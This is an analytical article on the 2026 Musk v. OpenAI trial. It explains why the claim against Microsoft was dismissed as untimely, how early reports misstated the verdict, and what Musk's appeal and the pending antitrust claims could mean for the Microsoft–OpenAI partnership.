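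Neither Michigan Public nor SiliconANGLE explained its figure. The totals may have risen because Wazzan's method depended on OpenAI's valuation, which had grown from $500 billion to $852 billion by the time of the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). But applying that increase to the whole January range gives about $134 billion to $229 billion, which matches neither later total. Only the January figures have a published breakdown for Microsoft.

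### Unwinding the restructuring

Musk called unwinding OpenAI's for-profit conversion his most fundamental request. For Microsoft, this was potentially more serious than the money he sought, because it threatened the uncapped stock and the access to OpenAI's technology that Microsoft had secured in an October 2025 deal (Fortune, 2025).

How much Microsoft would have lost depended on how far back the court's order reached. If the court had reversed only the 2025 restructuring, Microsoft would presumably have returned to its capped profit rights, which would have paid out only if OpenAI made enough profit. Microsoft would also have lost the extended technology rights and OpenAI's promise to buy $250 billion of Azure services, though it could have asked to regain its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

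Musk's wording went further, calling for OpenAI to become "a bona fide public charity" again, run as the nonprofit its founders had planned. Taken literally, this could have left Microsoft with no company to own a share of, and the court would have had to decide whether Microsoft should get its investment back. It would also have been hard to combine with full disgorgement, since Microsoft could not fairly both lose its stake and pay over the stake's value.

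Musk probably would not have got this order. His lawyers cited three cases in which courts had approved breaking up a merger, one of them a private suit filed four years after the deal closed. But those were competition cases, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed OpenAI's restructuring and not objected. OpenAI also noted that Musk had not asked the court to stop the restructuring when he learned its terms in September 2025, and that his own expert on nonprofits, Schizer, had testified that he was concerned about "earlier" restructurings. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff publicly attacked the deal the day after OpenAI announced it, saying the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), but he did not follow this with a request to the court until April.

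### The other orders

Musk also wanted a permanent injunction requiring OpenAI and its companies to put safety first and keep their research open. The court would have kept the power to punish violations, including in future product releases and fundraising. The injunction could have made Microsoft's licence much less valuable, because special access to technology is worth little when everyone can use it, but it would not have taken Microsoft's shares. In his August 2024 complaint, Musk had asked the court to rule on whether OpenAI's licence to Microsoft was valid, as HackerNoon's *Musk Wants It All* (2024) noted, but he did not list that among the orders he wanted in April 2026.

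OpenAI objected that the injunction would make a federal court supervise its business indefinitely. This was a serious practical problem because a judge would have had to decide, for example, whether OpenAI kept a model's weights secret for safety or to protect Microsoft's profits.

Finally, Musk asked the judge to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board and to remove both Altman and Brockman as officers of the for-profit company. Microsoft would have kept its stock and contracts, but the two executives it had offered to hire in 2023 would have lost those posts at OpenAI. OpenAI replied that under California law only a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general can sue to remove a charity's director, and Musk was none of these.

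Gonzalez Rogers was hearing arguments about remedies on 18 May while the jury deliberated. Michigan Public reported that she announced at 10:23 that morning, less than two hours after deliberations began, that the jury had reached a verdict. She dismissed the case without deciding what, if anything, Microsoft should have to give up.

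## Why the claim against Microsoft was dismissed

The case ended on the question of whether Musk had sued in time. A statute of limitations sets the limitation period, which is the time a plaintiff has to file a claim. These limits exist because witnesses forget, documents disappear, and people who hear no objection continue what they are doing.

The period normally starts once everything that makes up the claim has happened. Under the discovery rule, it starts later, when the plaintiff discovers the wrong or has reason to discover it. Suppose the free clinic starts charging patients in March 2019 and the donor has three years to sue. If the clinic posts its prices in the window, he has until March 2022. If it hides the charges and he learns of them in 2021, when a patient shows him a bill, he has until 2024. But if a patient complained to him in 2019 and he never asked the clinic about it,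 a court may well start the period in 2019, because a reasonable person would have asked.

*How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense* (Subburam, 2026) quotes a version of the rule that appears to come from the jury instructions. OpenAI first had to prove that the harm Musk claimed had happened before the cut-off date. Musk could still save his claim by persuading the jurors that he had not known "facts that would have caused a reasonable person to suspect" the harm, and could not have found them with reasonable diligence. His claim could therefore fail if he had good grounds to suspect the harm, even if he had not been certain of it.

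### The cut-off dates

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman on 5 August 2024. A claim with a three-year limit was too late if he knew or should have known of the wrong before 5 August 2021. Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans* derives the cutoff date for each claim from the judge's jury instructions.

| Claim | Defendants | Musk sued them on | Limit | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | 5 August 2024 | Three years | 5 August 2021 |
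| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | 5 August 2024 | Two years | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust | Microsoft | 14 November 2024 | Three years | 14 November 2021 |

The same article gives Microsoft's date as November 2022 in one place, which must be an error. MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026), which summarizes the verdict form, gives the date as November 2021.

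Musk needed the jurors to believe that he had no good reason to suspect a breach of trust until August 2021, Microsoft's part in it until November 2021, or unjust enrichment until August 2022. The time limit for the unjust enrichment claim was a year shorter because his lawyers had conceded in January that the claim rested on an implied agreement, not on fraud. The shorter limit made the cut-off later, so Musk had to explain why he had suspected nothing for longer.

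### Why the dates went to a jury

Before the trial, OpenAI tried to end the case by arguing that Musk had sued too late, both in its motion to dismiss and at summary judgment. In the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Gonzalez Rogers considered OpenAI's arguments that Musk had discovered the alleged fraud in 2017, when by his own sworn account he "started to suspect that he was being swindled", or in 2019, when he learned about the for-profit company.

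The judge would not decide without a trial that the time limit for Musk's claims against OpenAI began running in 2017. Altman and Brockman had reassured Musk after he voiced his doubts, and he had kept donating. She also found a real dispute about whether the time limit began running in 2019, because Musk said that OpenAI had told him too little. She quoted an earlier appeals decision that calls winning on this kind of question before trial an "extremely difficult burden." Microsoft based its own motion on its lack of knowledge, and she did not rule on the time limit for the claim against it.

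In March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) left it to the jury to address whether Musk had sued within each claim's limitation period. Musk dropped his fraud claims the following month, but the dispute about what he knew and when continued for the remaining claims.

### What Musk knew before August 2021

On 31 August 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet setting out the main terms for investing in OpenAI LP, the capped-profit partnership. Musk did not reply. At trial he acknowledged receiving it, but testified that a company with capped profits "hasn't violated the nonprofit's goal", according to Subburam. Gerrit De Vynck, a *Washington Post* reporter, told PBS that Musk had read only the first page of documents sent to him. That may well be true, but it is a weak answer under the discovery rule, because Musk could have learned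 the terms by reading the document he had.

Altman sent Musk a draft of the public announcement on 6 March 2019, and again Musk did not reply. When OpenAI announced the partnership five days later and the press picked it up, Musk wrote to Altman, asking him to make clear that "I have no financial interest in the for-profit arm". This is the best evidence that Musk understood early on that OpenAI had created a for-profit company and that people might think he had a share in it. Four months later Microsoft announced its $1 billion investment, and Musk conceded at trial that he had known about that too.

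These documents prove that Musk knew about the for-profit arm, which is not quite the same as knowing about a breach, because he objected to the business taking over the charity, not to the business existing. Nobody had told him that OpenAI had moved nearly all of the charity's intellectual property into the partnership. But OpenAI had announced that most of its staff were moving there, and Musk, a donor who was still paying the rent, could have asked what the charity had left.

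The defendants' lawyers also told the jury that OpenAI had spent Musk's money years earlier, Law360 reported. He made his last payment in September 2020, nearly eleven months before the earliest cut-off. This was a strong argument if the trust covered only his gifts, because OpenAI could hardly have misused them in 2023.

### The September 2020 post

In September 2020, after reports that Microsoft had obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, Musk publicly wrote that the arrangement "does seem like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

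Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, referred to this post throughout the trial and ended his closing argument with "Just remember the tweet". His colleague Jay Jurata later told Litigation Daily that those four words summed up the whole limitation defence. If the three-year limitation period began in September 2020, it expired in September 2023, about fourteen months before Musk sued Microsoft.

Musk's 2020 post was very useful to Microsoft because he said he had made openness a condition of his gifts. He wrote that OpenAI looked like the opposite of open, and he named Microsoft as the company responsible. It is therefore hard to argue that he had no reason to suspect a breach of that condition or Microsoft's part in it.

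Musk could argue that he was reacting to a news report, and that "seem" and "essentially" show he was giving an opinion. He could also point to Altman's later text reassuring him, which can matter because courts generally expect less suspicion from a person dealing with someone who owes him loyalty. But Altman's text was about the mission and the nonprofit, and it did not undo the exclusive licence Musk had complained about.

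The defendants relied on the post while also saying that nobody had done anything wrong, which was slightly awkward. Local News Matters fairly called the two positions "not completely contradictory". The jurors only had to decide when Musk had reason to suspect the harm he alleged, and they could do that without believing the allegation.

### Musk's reply

Musk said that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he saw how far it had gone only around the time of Microsoft's $10 billion deal. He testified that he slowly realised, in three phases, that OpenAI was making money out of the charity. The third phase began around 2022, timing that The Ringer (2026) called convenient. Reports of his testimony and his lawyers' arguments put his discovery at various points between 2022 and early 2023. The difference hardly mattered for the trust claim, but a date in the first half of 2022 would have been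 too early for the unjust enrichment claim.

Musk's lawyers had some good evidence that OpenAI had reassured him. In March 2019 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had set up the partnership so that "all investors are clear that they should never expect a profit". A donor who was told this might reasonably have worried less about the investors. Musk's side also called OpenAI's public statements "bare bones" and said they hid how high the profit cap was.

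In his closing argument, Steven Molo called the 2023 deal a "horse of a different color" from the ones before it. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports his two arguments, that the breach was not complete until 2023, or at least that Musk was not aware of it until then. Musk did not need the discovery rule if the breach happened in 2023, because he sued within two years. But if it happened in 2019, when OpenAI moved its staff and technology, he needed the jurors to believe that he could not have found out.

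Both arguments had a weak point. The 2023 deal was still capped and built on rights Microsoft already held, so it looked more like a continuation than a change of direction. The 2019 transfer was a much clearer break, but OpenAI had announced much of it. Swift (2026), in *Jurors in Musk-OpenAI trial in US face tough call*, expected the timing questions to make jurors grapple with "two seemingly improbable assertions" from the testimony. Subburam used AI assistance to draft a motion for each side on the question and found that both read well.

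### The advisory jury and its form

Gonzalez Rogers limited the nine jurors to an advisory role in April, according to Daily Journal, though she had said she would probably follow their verdict. Under the federal rules, a judge who sits with an advisory jury must still find the facts herself. Courts rarely use such juries. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that a jury helps make the outcome look legitimate, but that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court.

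The verdict form had eight questions, three of them about limitation periods. The Ringer reported that both sides had agreed in advance to the instructions, under which jurors were to consider timing first. According to Chakraborty, if the jurors found that both claims against OpenAI were filed too late, they were to sign the form without answering any other questions.

The skipped questions included whether Microsoft had aided a breach and whether the claim against Microsoft was itself too late. They also covered two other defences, laches and unclean hands. Laches applies when a plaintiff's unreasonable delay has harmed the defendant. Unclean hands applies when the plaintiff has committed misconduct connected with the dispute. OpenAI accused Musk of such misconduct for trying to hire away its staff to build a competitor.

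### 18 May 2026

The jurors began deliberating at 8:30 on Monday morning, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Gold and Delouya of CNN reported that they deliberated for about 90 minutes. Musk's damages expert had been testifying to the judge for an hour when the clerk interrupted to say there was a verdict.

The jurors unanimously found that the claims for breach of charitable trust (Question 1) and unjust enrichment (Question 3) were brought too late. They left the rest of the verdict form blank.

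The jurors may have needed so little time because the cut-off dates made the second answer follow from the first. If Musk should have suspected the harm by August 2021, he should also have suspected it by August 2022. The jurors therefore had, in effect, one question to decide, and nearly every lawyer had discussed it over the previous three weeks.

Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the jury's findings as the court's own. "I think there is a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding," she said, "which is why I was prepared to dismiss it on the spot." She dismissed both claims against OpenAI as untimely, dismissed the claim against Microsoft along with them, and told the lawyers that a brief written ruling would follow.

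### Why the claim against Microsoft fell too

A claim of aiding and abetting depends on a breach by someone else, so it fails if a jury finds that there was no breach. The jurors in this case found that Musk had waited too long to sue over the alleged breach, which does not mean that no breach occurred.

In the clinic example, the donor may miss his deadline to sue the charity, but the charity has still broken its promise and the lender has still helped it. If the lender hid its role so well that the donor learned of it only last year, he might still have a claim against the lender after losing his claim against the charity. So a late underlying claim does not automatically make the claim against the helper late. It did in this case, for more specific reasons.

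One reason is procedural. Musk's side had agreed to the verdict form's instructions, under which the jurors were to stop if they found that the two claims against OpenAI had been filed too late. His lawyers would have had difficulty arguing on 18 May that the jurors should go back and consider Microsoft separately.

The other reason is that the claim against Microsoft, judged separately, would very probably have failed because Musk sued too late. Its cut-off was in November 2021, three months after the cut-off for the trust claim. The jurors found that Musk had reason to suspect the breach by August, so they could hardly have decided otherwise for November. The only remaining question would have been whether he also had reason to suspect Microsoft's involvement, and he had written in 2020 that Microsoft had captured OpenAI.

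A serious objection to this is that, by the end of the trial, Musk complained of only one of Microsoft's investments, the $10 billion of January 2023. That deal came fourteen months after the cut-off for the claim against Microsoft, so Musk could not have discovered it in 2021. Taken alone, a complaint about that deal was in time.

If the jurors had agreed with Molo that the 2023 deal was the breach, they would also have had to find the trust claim against OpenAI in time. They found it late, which means they placed the harm Musk claimed before August 2021. Microsoft could not have contributed in 2023 to harm that was already complete.

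Musk's best way around this would have been to treat the 2023 deal as a new breach with its own limitation period, which California law sometimes allows. In *Aryeh v. Canon*, the state Supreme Court decision that Gonzalez Rogers cited for the discovery rule, a man who leased copiers noticed that he was being overcharged but waited years to sue. The court let him sue over the recent charges because each one was a new wrong. The comparison is plausible because a trustee's duty also continues from year to year.

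The *Aryeh* rule does not fit Musk's claim very well. In *Aryeh*, each of Canon's bills was a charge that the customer could dispute separately. Musk had argued before trial that all of Microsoft's investments helped OpenAI to break its duties, which sounds like one long breach. To use the rule, he would have had to show that the 2023 deal broke the trust in a way that the earlier ones had not, and then limit his claim to what that deal added.

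### How long the limit should have been

California courts generally apply the same limitation period to aiding and abetting as to the wrong the defendant aided. A state appeal court stated this rule in *American Master Lease*, the 2014 decision that Gonzalez Rogers relied on for disgorgement. Her instructions were consistent with the rule, setting a three-year period for both the breach of trust and aiding it.

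The same decision gives two periods for breach of fiduciary duty: three years if the breach was fraudulent, and four if it was not. Musk had dropped his fraud claims, and the claim against Microsoft had begun as one about fiduciary duty, so he could at least argue for four years. Even then, the post Cohen relied on most would have counted against him, because Musk wrote it in September 2020 and the four years before he sued Microsoft began on 14 November 2020.

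The claim against Microsoft was arguably the most vulnerable to the time limit. Before the verdict, reporters at Local News Matters gave three AI chatbots the jury instructions, the verdict form and 33 of their own articles, and asked each to fill in the form. Perplexity found every claim too late. Claude and ChatGPT found the claims against OpenAI in time but the one against Microsoft too late. The reporters warned against giving these results much weight, since the chatbots had relied on news stories and had not heard any witnesses. The results do at least show that the claim against Microsoft could be found late even if the claims against OpenAI were not.

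### Reports that Microsoft was cleared

Some of the first reports went beyond what the jury found. Tolomia (2026), in *Sam Altman beat Elon Musk in the AI world's biggest courtroom battle*, wrote that Microsoft had been "cleared of all claims" and that the judge had endorsed a conclusion that it "bore no liability". Schrager (2026), in an early Daily Journal story, *Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders*, wrote that the company "was found not liable".

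Microsoft escaped liability on this claim because the judge dismissed it. But the jurors reached no conclusion about Microsoft, and the judge did not find that it was unaware of a breach or that it gave no help.

Other reports were closer but still wrong. The fuller Daily Journal story said the jury found for Microsoft on limitation grounds, and Tom's Hardware said it found that all the claims were filed too late. The jurors left Microsoft's limitation question blank, along with the others. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) correctly reported that the form had answers about the statute of limitations but none about the allegations.

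The jury only had to find that Musk had reason to suspect wrongdoing before the cut-off in August 2021. FindLaw overstated this when it wrote that jurors concluded he was aware before 2021 that OpenAI was no longer a nonprofit. The original OpenAI was a nonprofit throughout. Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* (2026) is more accurate in saying that he had enough information years earlier to bring the case.

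### "Calendar technicality"

Musk said that the judge and jury had never ruled on the merits and had decided the case on "a calendar technicality". He said he would appeal, and accused Gonzalez Rogers of having "simply used the jury as a fig leaf", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In more measured terms, Molo called the limitation defence technical and pointed out that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust".

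William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, told reporters, "It's not a technical decision, it's a substantive one." He interpreted the verdict as a finding that Musk had delayed his claims in order to use them against a competitor. His colleague Sarah Eddy was more careful, telling Litigation Daily that the evidence on timing and the evidence on the merits largely overlapped. OpenAI, she said, used the same history to prove both that Musk knew about the plans for a for-profit company and that nobody had deceived him.

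Molo is right about what the jury left undecided, and Savitt claimed too much. The verdict form had no question about why Musk had delayed, so the jurors did not find that he was holding his claims back as a weapon. They also made no finding on Savitt's other claim, that OpenAI was a mission-driven nonprofit. Eddy is right that the evidence overlapped, but the jurors could have accepted her whole chronology and still thought that OpenAI had broken a trust in 2019.

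"Technicality" is also a poor description, because it suits a case in which a lawyer files a day late and nobody disputes the facts. Here the jurors heard Musk explain over several days what he had known and why he had not acted on it, and they did not excuse his delay. The "fig leaf" remark is slightly more justified, since the decision was legally the judge's and the jury could only advise her. But she had said so openly, and she agreed with the jurors about the evidence.

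Musk also wrote that there was no question that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity: "The only question is WHEN they did it!" The defendants had asked the jury to consider that question. The timing mattered to Microsoft because it had invested $1 billion when Musk wrote in 2020 that it had captured OpenAI, and it invested another $12 billion before he first went to court. If he had sued in 2020, Microsoft could have considered his claim before deciding whether to risk the additional $12 billion.

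## Whether the ruling removed the legal risk to the partnership

A legal overhang is an unresolved lawsuit that investors treat as a risk to a company's value or plans. It can hold down the share price even when the company will probably win. If a company has a one in ten chance of having to pay $20 billion, a careful buyer might offer about $2 billion less for it, and slightly less still because nobody knows how long the case will last. That discount should disappear once the case is over.

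Dan Ives, an analyst at the brokerage Wedbush, said the verdict had removed a significant overhang from OpenAI's possible initial public offering (IPO), according to Seetharaman, Stempel and Bensinger in *OpenAI defeats Elon Musk's lawsuit, removes obstacle to IPO*. In written comments quoted in *OpenAI Wins Legal Battle With Musk, Eyes Gigantic IPO Next* (2026), he said the decision lifted a "$134 billion overhang on the company's operations" and that OpenAI could now concentrate on "capitalizing on the AI Revolution". Ives has an interest in such news because an exchange-traded fund launched in 2025 carries his name and invests in AI companies drawn from his research. Microsoft was among its first holdings.

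Ives's figure overstates what OpenAI stood to lose because it includes about $25 billion that Musk wanted from Microsoft. By the time of the trial, Musk was also asking for the money to go to OpenAI's charitable arm (Fortune, 2026), so most of OpenAI's share would have been paid by the charity and returned to it.

But Ives was talking about OpenAI. His view applies to Microsoft and the partnership only if the suit threatened them, the dismissal ended that threat, and their prospects depended on the result.

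"The facts and the timeline in this case have long been clear", Microsoft told Fortune in a brief statement. It welcomed the jury's decision to dismiss the claims as untimely and said it remained committed to its work with OpenAI, Goldman reported. In fact, the judge dismissed the claims, and the jury never considered whether the claim against Microsoft was filed too late. Microsoft was otherwise careful in its wording and did not say that the court had cleared it of helping a breach.

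### What the suit threatened

Microsoft was worth roughly $3 trillion in May 2026, so the largest sum Musk's expert sought from it was less than 1% of its value. A one in ten chance of losing that much would justify a discount of less than 0.1%. Microsoft's shares often move by more than that in an hour, so their price on 18 May is a poor measure of what the ruling was worth. The shares had fallen by nearly 10% over the previous year while the S&P 500 rose by about 27%, but a claim of this size can explain very little of that gap.

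Unwinding the restructuring was a bigger danger to Microsoft than the money Musk sought. Microsoft's stake was worth at least $200 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation, about eight times the largest sum Musk wanted from Microsoft. Even if Microsoft had regained its old capped profit rights, it would have lost stock that it could eventually sell.

There were good reasons to think this unlikely. Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn wrote during the first week of the trial that "Most legal analysts say Musk's case is weak", and Goldman quoted his analysis after the verdict. Kahn had expected Musk to settle at the last minute and had long suspected that Musk's aim was the lawsuit itself, whether or not he won.

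Musk's case against the restructuring had also lost one of its main arguments. According to OpenAI's April 2026 filing, Musk argued when he sought a preliminary injunction that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had not approved OpenAI's plan and might never do so. OpenAI then changed the plan, and both attorneys general reviewed the new version without objecting. By the time of the trial, a judge who unwound the restructuring would have been overriding the outcome of a review by the two officials who supervise the charity.

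Still, the threat was real. Meyer (2025), in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*, pointed out that the refusal of an injunction did not end the case, because Gonzalez Rogers had offered a quick trial. She later found enough evidence to hold one. She would also have decided the remedies herself, with wide discretion, which made them harder to predict than damages set by a formula. Kahn was surprised that the case had come to trial, which suggests that confident observers had already underestimated it.

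Investors behaved as if the risk was small. OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion to $852 billion while the suit was pending. Microsoft accepted ordinary stock in the restructured company in October 2025, almost a year after Musk sued it. Neither fact proves that anyone ignored the lawsuit, since an investor may have wanted a lower price because of it. But the suit did not stop OpenAI from raising money or the two companies from making new agreements.

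Ives's point about distraction was better supported. The case took up the time of Altman, Brockman, Nadella and Scott, and made years of private correspondence public. The dismissal ended the demands on their time but could not undo the disclosures. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), Carl Tobias, a law professor at the University of Richmond, said the "dirty laundry" might hurt reputations and have effects nobody could anticipate. Most of the damaging testimony concerned Altman's honesty, so OpenAI was more exposed to these risks than Microsoft.

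### Musk's appeal

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, because the ruling had created "a precedent to loot charities", according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026). Seetharaman and colleagues wrote that his lawyer Marc Toberoff similarly told reporters that startups might now begin as nonprofits, add for-profit companies to grow, and make their directors rich, which he called "a brand new formula for Silicon Valley".

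The ruling is a weak precedent. A trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, and this one depended on what a particular donor had reason to suspect by a particular date. A donor who sued promptly would not have Musk's timing problem. A Ninth Circuit decision against Musk would carry much more weight, so his appeal risked creating the kind of precedent he had warned about.

Musk also could not immediately appeal as of right. Federal appeals courts normally wait until the trial court has finished the whole case, and the antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still unresolved. He therefore asked for permission to bring an interlocutory appeal, which is an appeal before the case ends. Four days after the verdict, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told Litigation Daily that the company opposed the request.

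Federal law offers two main routes to an early appeal. A judge can certify an order for appeal if it involves an important question of law, there is real room for disagreement about the answer, and an immediate appeal might end the case sooner. The appeals court can still refuse to hear the appeal. The judge can also enter a final judgment on some of the claims if she finds no good reason to wait for the others.

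The first route suits Musk badly. According to Seetharaman and colleagues, Gonzalez Rogers said after the verdict that he might face an uphill battle because whether he had sued in time was a factual question. The second route suits him better because she had already separated the charity claims from the antitrust claims, and the two sets required different evidence. OpenAI could reply that both phases involve the same companies and contracts, so the appeals court might have to learn the same history twice.

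### How appeal judges would treat the finding

Because the jury was advisory, the appeals court would review Gonzalez Rogers's own findings of fact, and could set them aside only if they were clearly erroneous. The Supreme Court has held that if the evidence reasonably supports two accounts of what happened, a trial judge's choice between them cannot be clear error. If the jury's verdict had been binding, the appeals court would instead ask whether a reasonable jury could have reached it on the evidence.

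That standard would be hard for Musk to meet. He would have to show the Ninth Circuit that Gonzalez Rogers made a definite mistake in finding that a reasonable donor would have suspected the harm by August 2021. Showing that he honestly believed Altman's reassurances would not be enough. His own 2020 statement that OpenAI looked like "the opposite of open" makes the finding harder to challenge.

Bloomberg Law reported that the use of an advisory jury could be a crucial element in any challenge. A judge who sits with such a jury has to state her own findings and legal conclusions, and the jurors' form could not supply them because the jurors only ticked boxes and gave no reasons. If her written ruling did not adequately explain how she reached her conclusion, the Ninth Circuit could send the case back for a fuller explanation, which would cause delay but would not require a different result.

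Musk would have trouble objecting to the use of an advisory jury, because he, OpenAI and Microsoft all agreed to it on 16 April, along with the plan to try liability before remedies (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury*). His agreement also undercuts his remark that the judge had used the jury as a fig leaf.

Musk would have a better chance on appeal with questions of law, which appeal judges decide afresh. He could argue that the limitation period should have been four years, or that Microsoft's 2023 investment was a new breach with its own limitation period. But an appeals court will usually not hear an argument that a party failed to raise at trial, or a complaint about jury instructions the party accepted, and both sides had agreed to the instructions in this case.

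### What a successful appeal would mean for Microsoft

If the Ninth Circuit revived the claim for breach of charitable trust, the claim against Microsoft would probably be revived too. Musk would then need a new trial on the questions the jurors did not answer, including what Microsoft knew.

Microsoft would still have every defence it used in 2026. It could argue that it knew of no breach, and that Musk had sued it too late, regardless of whether he had sued OpenAI in time. Its lawyers could also prepare with a full transcript of Musk's testimony. Musk's lawyers could do the same with Nadella's and Scott's testimony, but Musk had the harder points to prove.

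Microsoft and OpenAI could also ask the Ninth Circuit to uphold the dismissal on the ground that Musk had no right to sue. In the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Gonzalez Rogers held that someone who creates a charitable trust has standing to enforce it. She relied partly on the latest edition of the Restatement of Trusts, which expressly includes this rule. She also cited a 2005 California appeal decision that let a donor's suit against the University of California, Los Angeles, go ahead. The donor had endowed a professorship in heart and chest surgery and accused the university of filling it with someone unqualified.

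That decision helps Musk, but his position was weaker than the donor's. The professorship came with conditions, and the money was to go to another medical school if UCLA failed to meet them. Musk had no document with comparable terms. The Ninth Circuit might also be less willing than Gonzalez Rogers to follow what she had earlier called "the modern trend", because California's highest court based its leading decision on an older edition of the Restatement.

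California's attorney general could in theory bring the case that Musk brought too late, because he has the power to enforce a charitable trust, which nobody else had before 1964. Musk's delay would not necessarily count against the attorney general. But the attorney general had reviewed the restructuring without objecting and had accepted Microsoft's new stake, so Microsoft had far less to fear from him than from Musk, a competitor who wanted to cancel that stake.

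### The antitrust claims

The dismissal did not affect phase two, where eight of Musk's original sixteen claims against Microsoft were still pending. Most concern Microsoft's alleged use of its money, cloud service and agreements with OpenAI to restrict competition. Musk's company xAI, which now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX, is also a plaintiff.

Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI's Future* (2026) argued that people might remember the trial as the first antitrust case of the AI era, "even though antitrust appears nowhere in the complaint". The quoted statement is wrong, because the complaint contains several antitrust claims, which the court had postponed. The commentary is more useful on what is at stake, namely whether the leading AI companies will become independent competitors or continue to depend on the large technology companies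 for money and computing.

If they succeeded, these claims could hurt Microsoft more than the charity claim could. Federal antitrust law triples a winning plaintiff's damages. One claim alleges that Microsoft unlawfully acquired stock and assets of OpenAI, and a court can order a company to sell what it unlawfully acquired, even when the plaintiff is a private company. The merger cases Musk had cited against the restructuring fit this claim much better than they fit a dispute about a charity.

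The time-limit defence that ended phase one will also help less here. A private plaintiff has four years to seek damages under federal antitrust law, and Musk founded xAI only in 2023. Microsoft could still argue that complaints about its 2019 agreement came too late, but xAI could hardly have sued in 2020 over harm to a business that did not exist.

On the merits, though, the claims look weak. Gonzalez Rogers had already refused, for lack of evidence, to grant an injunction over the alleged pact to keep investors away from competitors. According to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026), the judge said after the verdict that one lesson of the trial was that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry". Swift thought three weeks of testimony about how fiercely AI companies compete would not make the allegations easier to prove.

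Microsoft's account of the partnership at trial was close to an antitrust defence. Its witnesses said the company had been behind Google in AI and had backed a small laboratory that nobody else would fund. Jay Jurata, one of its lawyers, told Litigation Daily that the partnership had helped OpenAI succeed and "helped Microsoft become more competitive itself". Antitrust law generally favours an agreement that creates a strong new competitor, even if the agreement has some restrictive terms.

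Musk and xAI could answer that an agreement that creates one competitor can still be used to keep out later ones. Some trial evidence would help them. Microsoft had an exclusive licence and was for years OpenAI's only cloud supplier, and Nadella opposed two possible OpenAI directors because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. But Musk and xAI would also have to show that this conduct injured xAI by reducing competition, which could be harder because xAI had raised more than $11 billion by early 2025.

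OpenAI moved to dismiss the rest of Musk's case, and Savitt said the motion was still pending on 22 May. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reported on 10 July that Musk had won an order that could lead the court to consider his antitrust claims against both companies. The order kept the claims alive but did not find them valid. Swift and Wilts doubted that the claims would succeed, given the judge's scepticism and the defence Microsoft had offered at trial.

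Musk appeared to be the only private litigant to have broadly challenged the alliances between AI developers and large technology companies. He was also suing OpenAI and Apple in Texas. Federal antitrust enforcers had also examined these alliances, and they can demand documents that a private plaintiff would struggle to get. Microsoft's antitrust risk therefore did not depend entirely on whether Musk pursued his claims.

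Some of the original claims are very unlikely to come back. The American Bazaar reported that in August 2025 Gonzalez Rogers let OpenAI's counterclaims proceed and dismissed the claims Musk had rewritten after her May ruling, including some against Microsoft. These evidently included the racketeering claims. She did not let him rewrite them again, so he could revive them only on appeal. OpenAI's counterclaims are against Musk and xAI and pose no direct risk to Microsoft.

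### The ChatGPT users' suit

Microsoft also faced a lawsuit over the partnership that was unrelated to Musk's donations. A group of ChatGPT users accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. They sued as a proposed class, seeking to represent other users in the same position.

Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reported that in September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed the users' antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to arbitration. Arbitration is a private procedure in which customers often have to bring their claims one at a time. Few people would do that over the price of a subscription, so a company that gets a dispute sent to arbitration has often won the case. Microsoft failed to get this, so the rest of the suit stayed in court.

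The users described OpenAI as Microsoft's victim in the cloud agreement, while Musk described the same agreement as part of a scheme by the two companies against everyone else. Microsoft could use each account against the other, but a court would not have to accept all of either one, because an agreement can benefit OpenAI's owners while leaving its customers with a slower or more expensive product.

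The failure of the antitrust claim is modestly encouraging for Microsoft in phase two, since both cases attack its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud supplier. But it does not settle anything in that phase, because an exclusive deal harms customers and competitors in different ways, and a court can reject one group's claim without rejecting the other's.

### A partnership that was already changing

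The companies changed their relationship before the verdict. The October 2025 agreement ended Microsoft's right of first refusal to provide OpenAI's computing. In late April 2026, as the trial was starting, they announced another revision. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology became non-exclusive, though it still ran to 2032, and OpenAI became free to sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI would continue to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, but only up to a fixed total.

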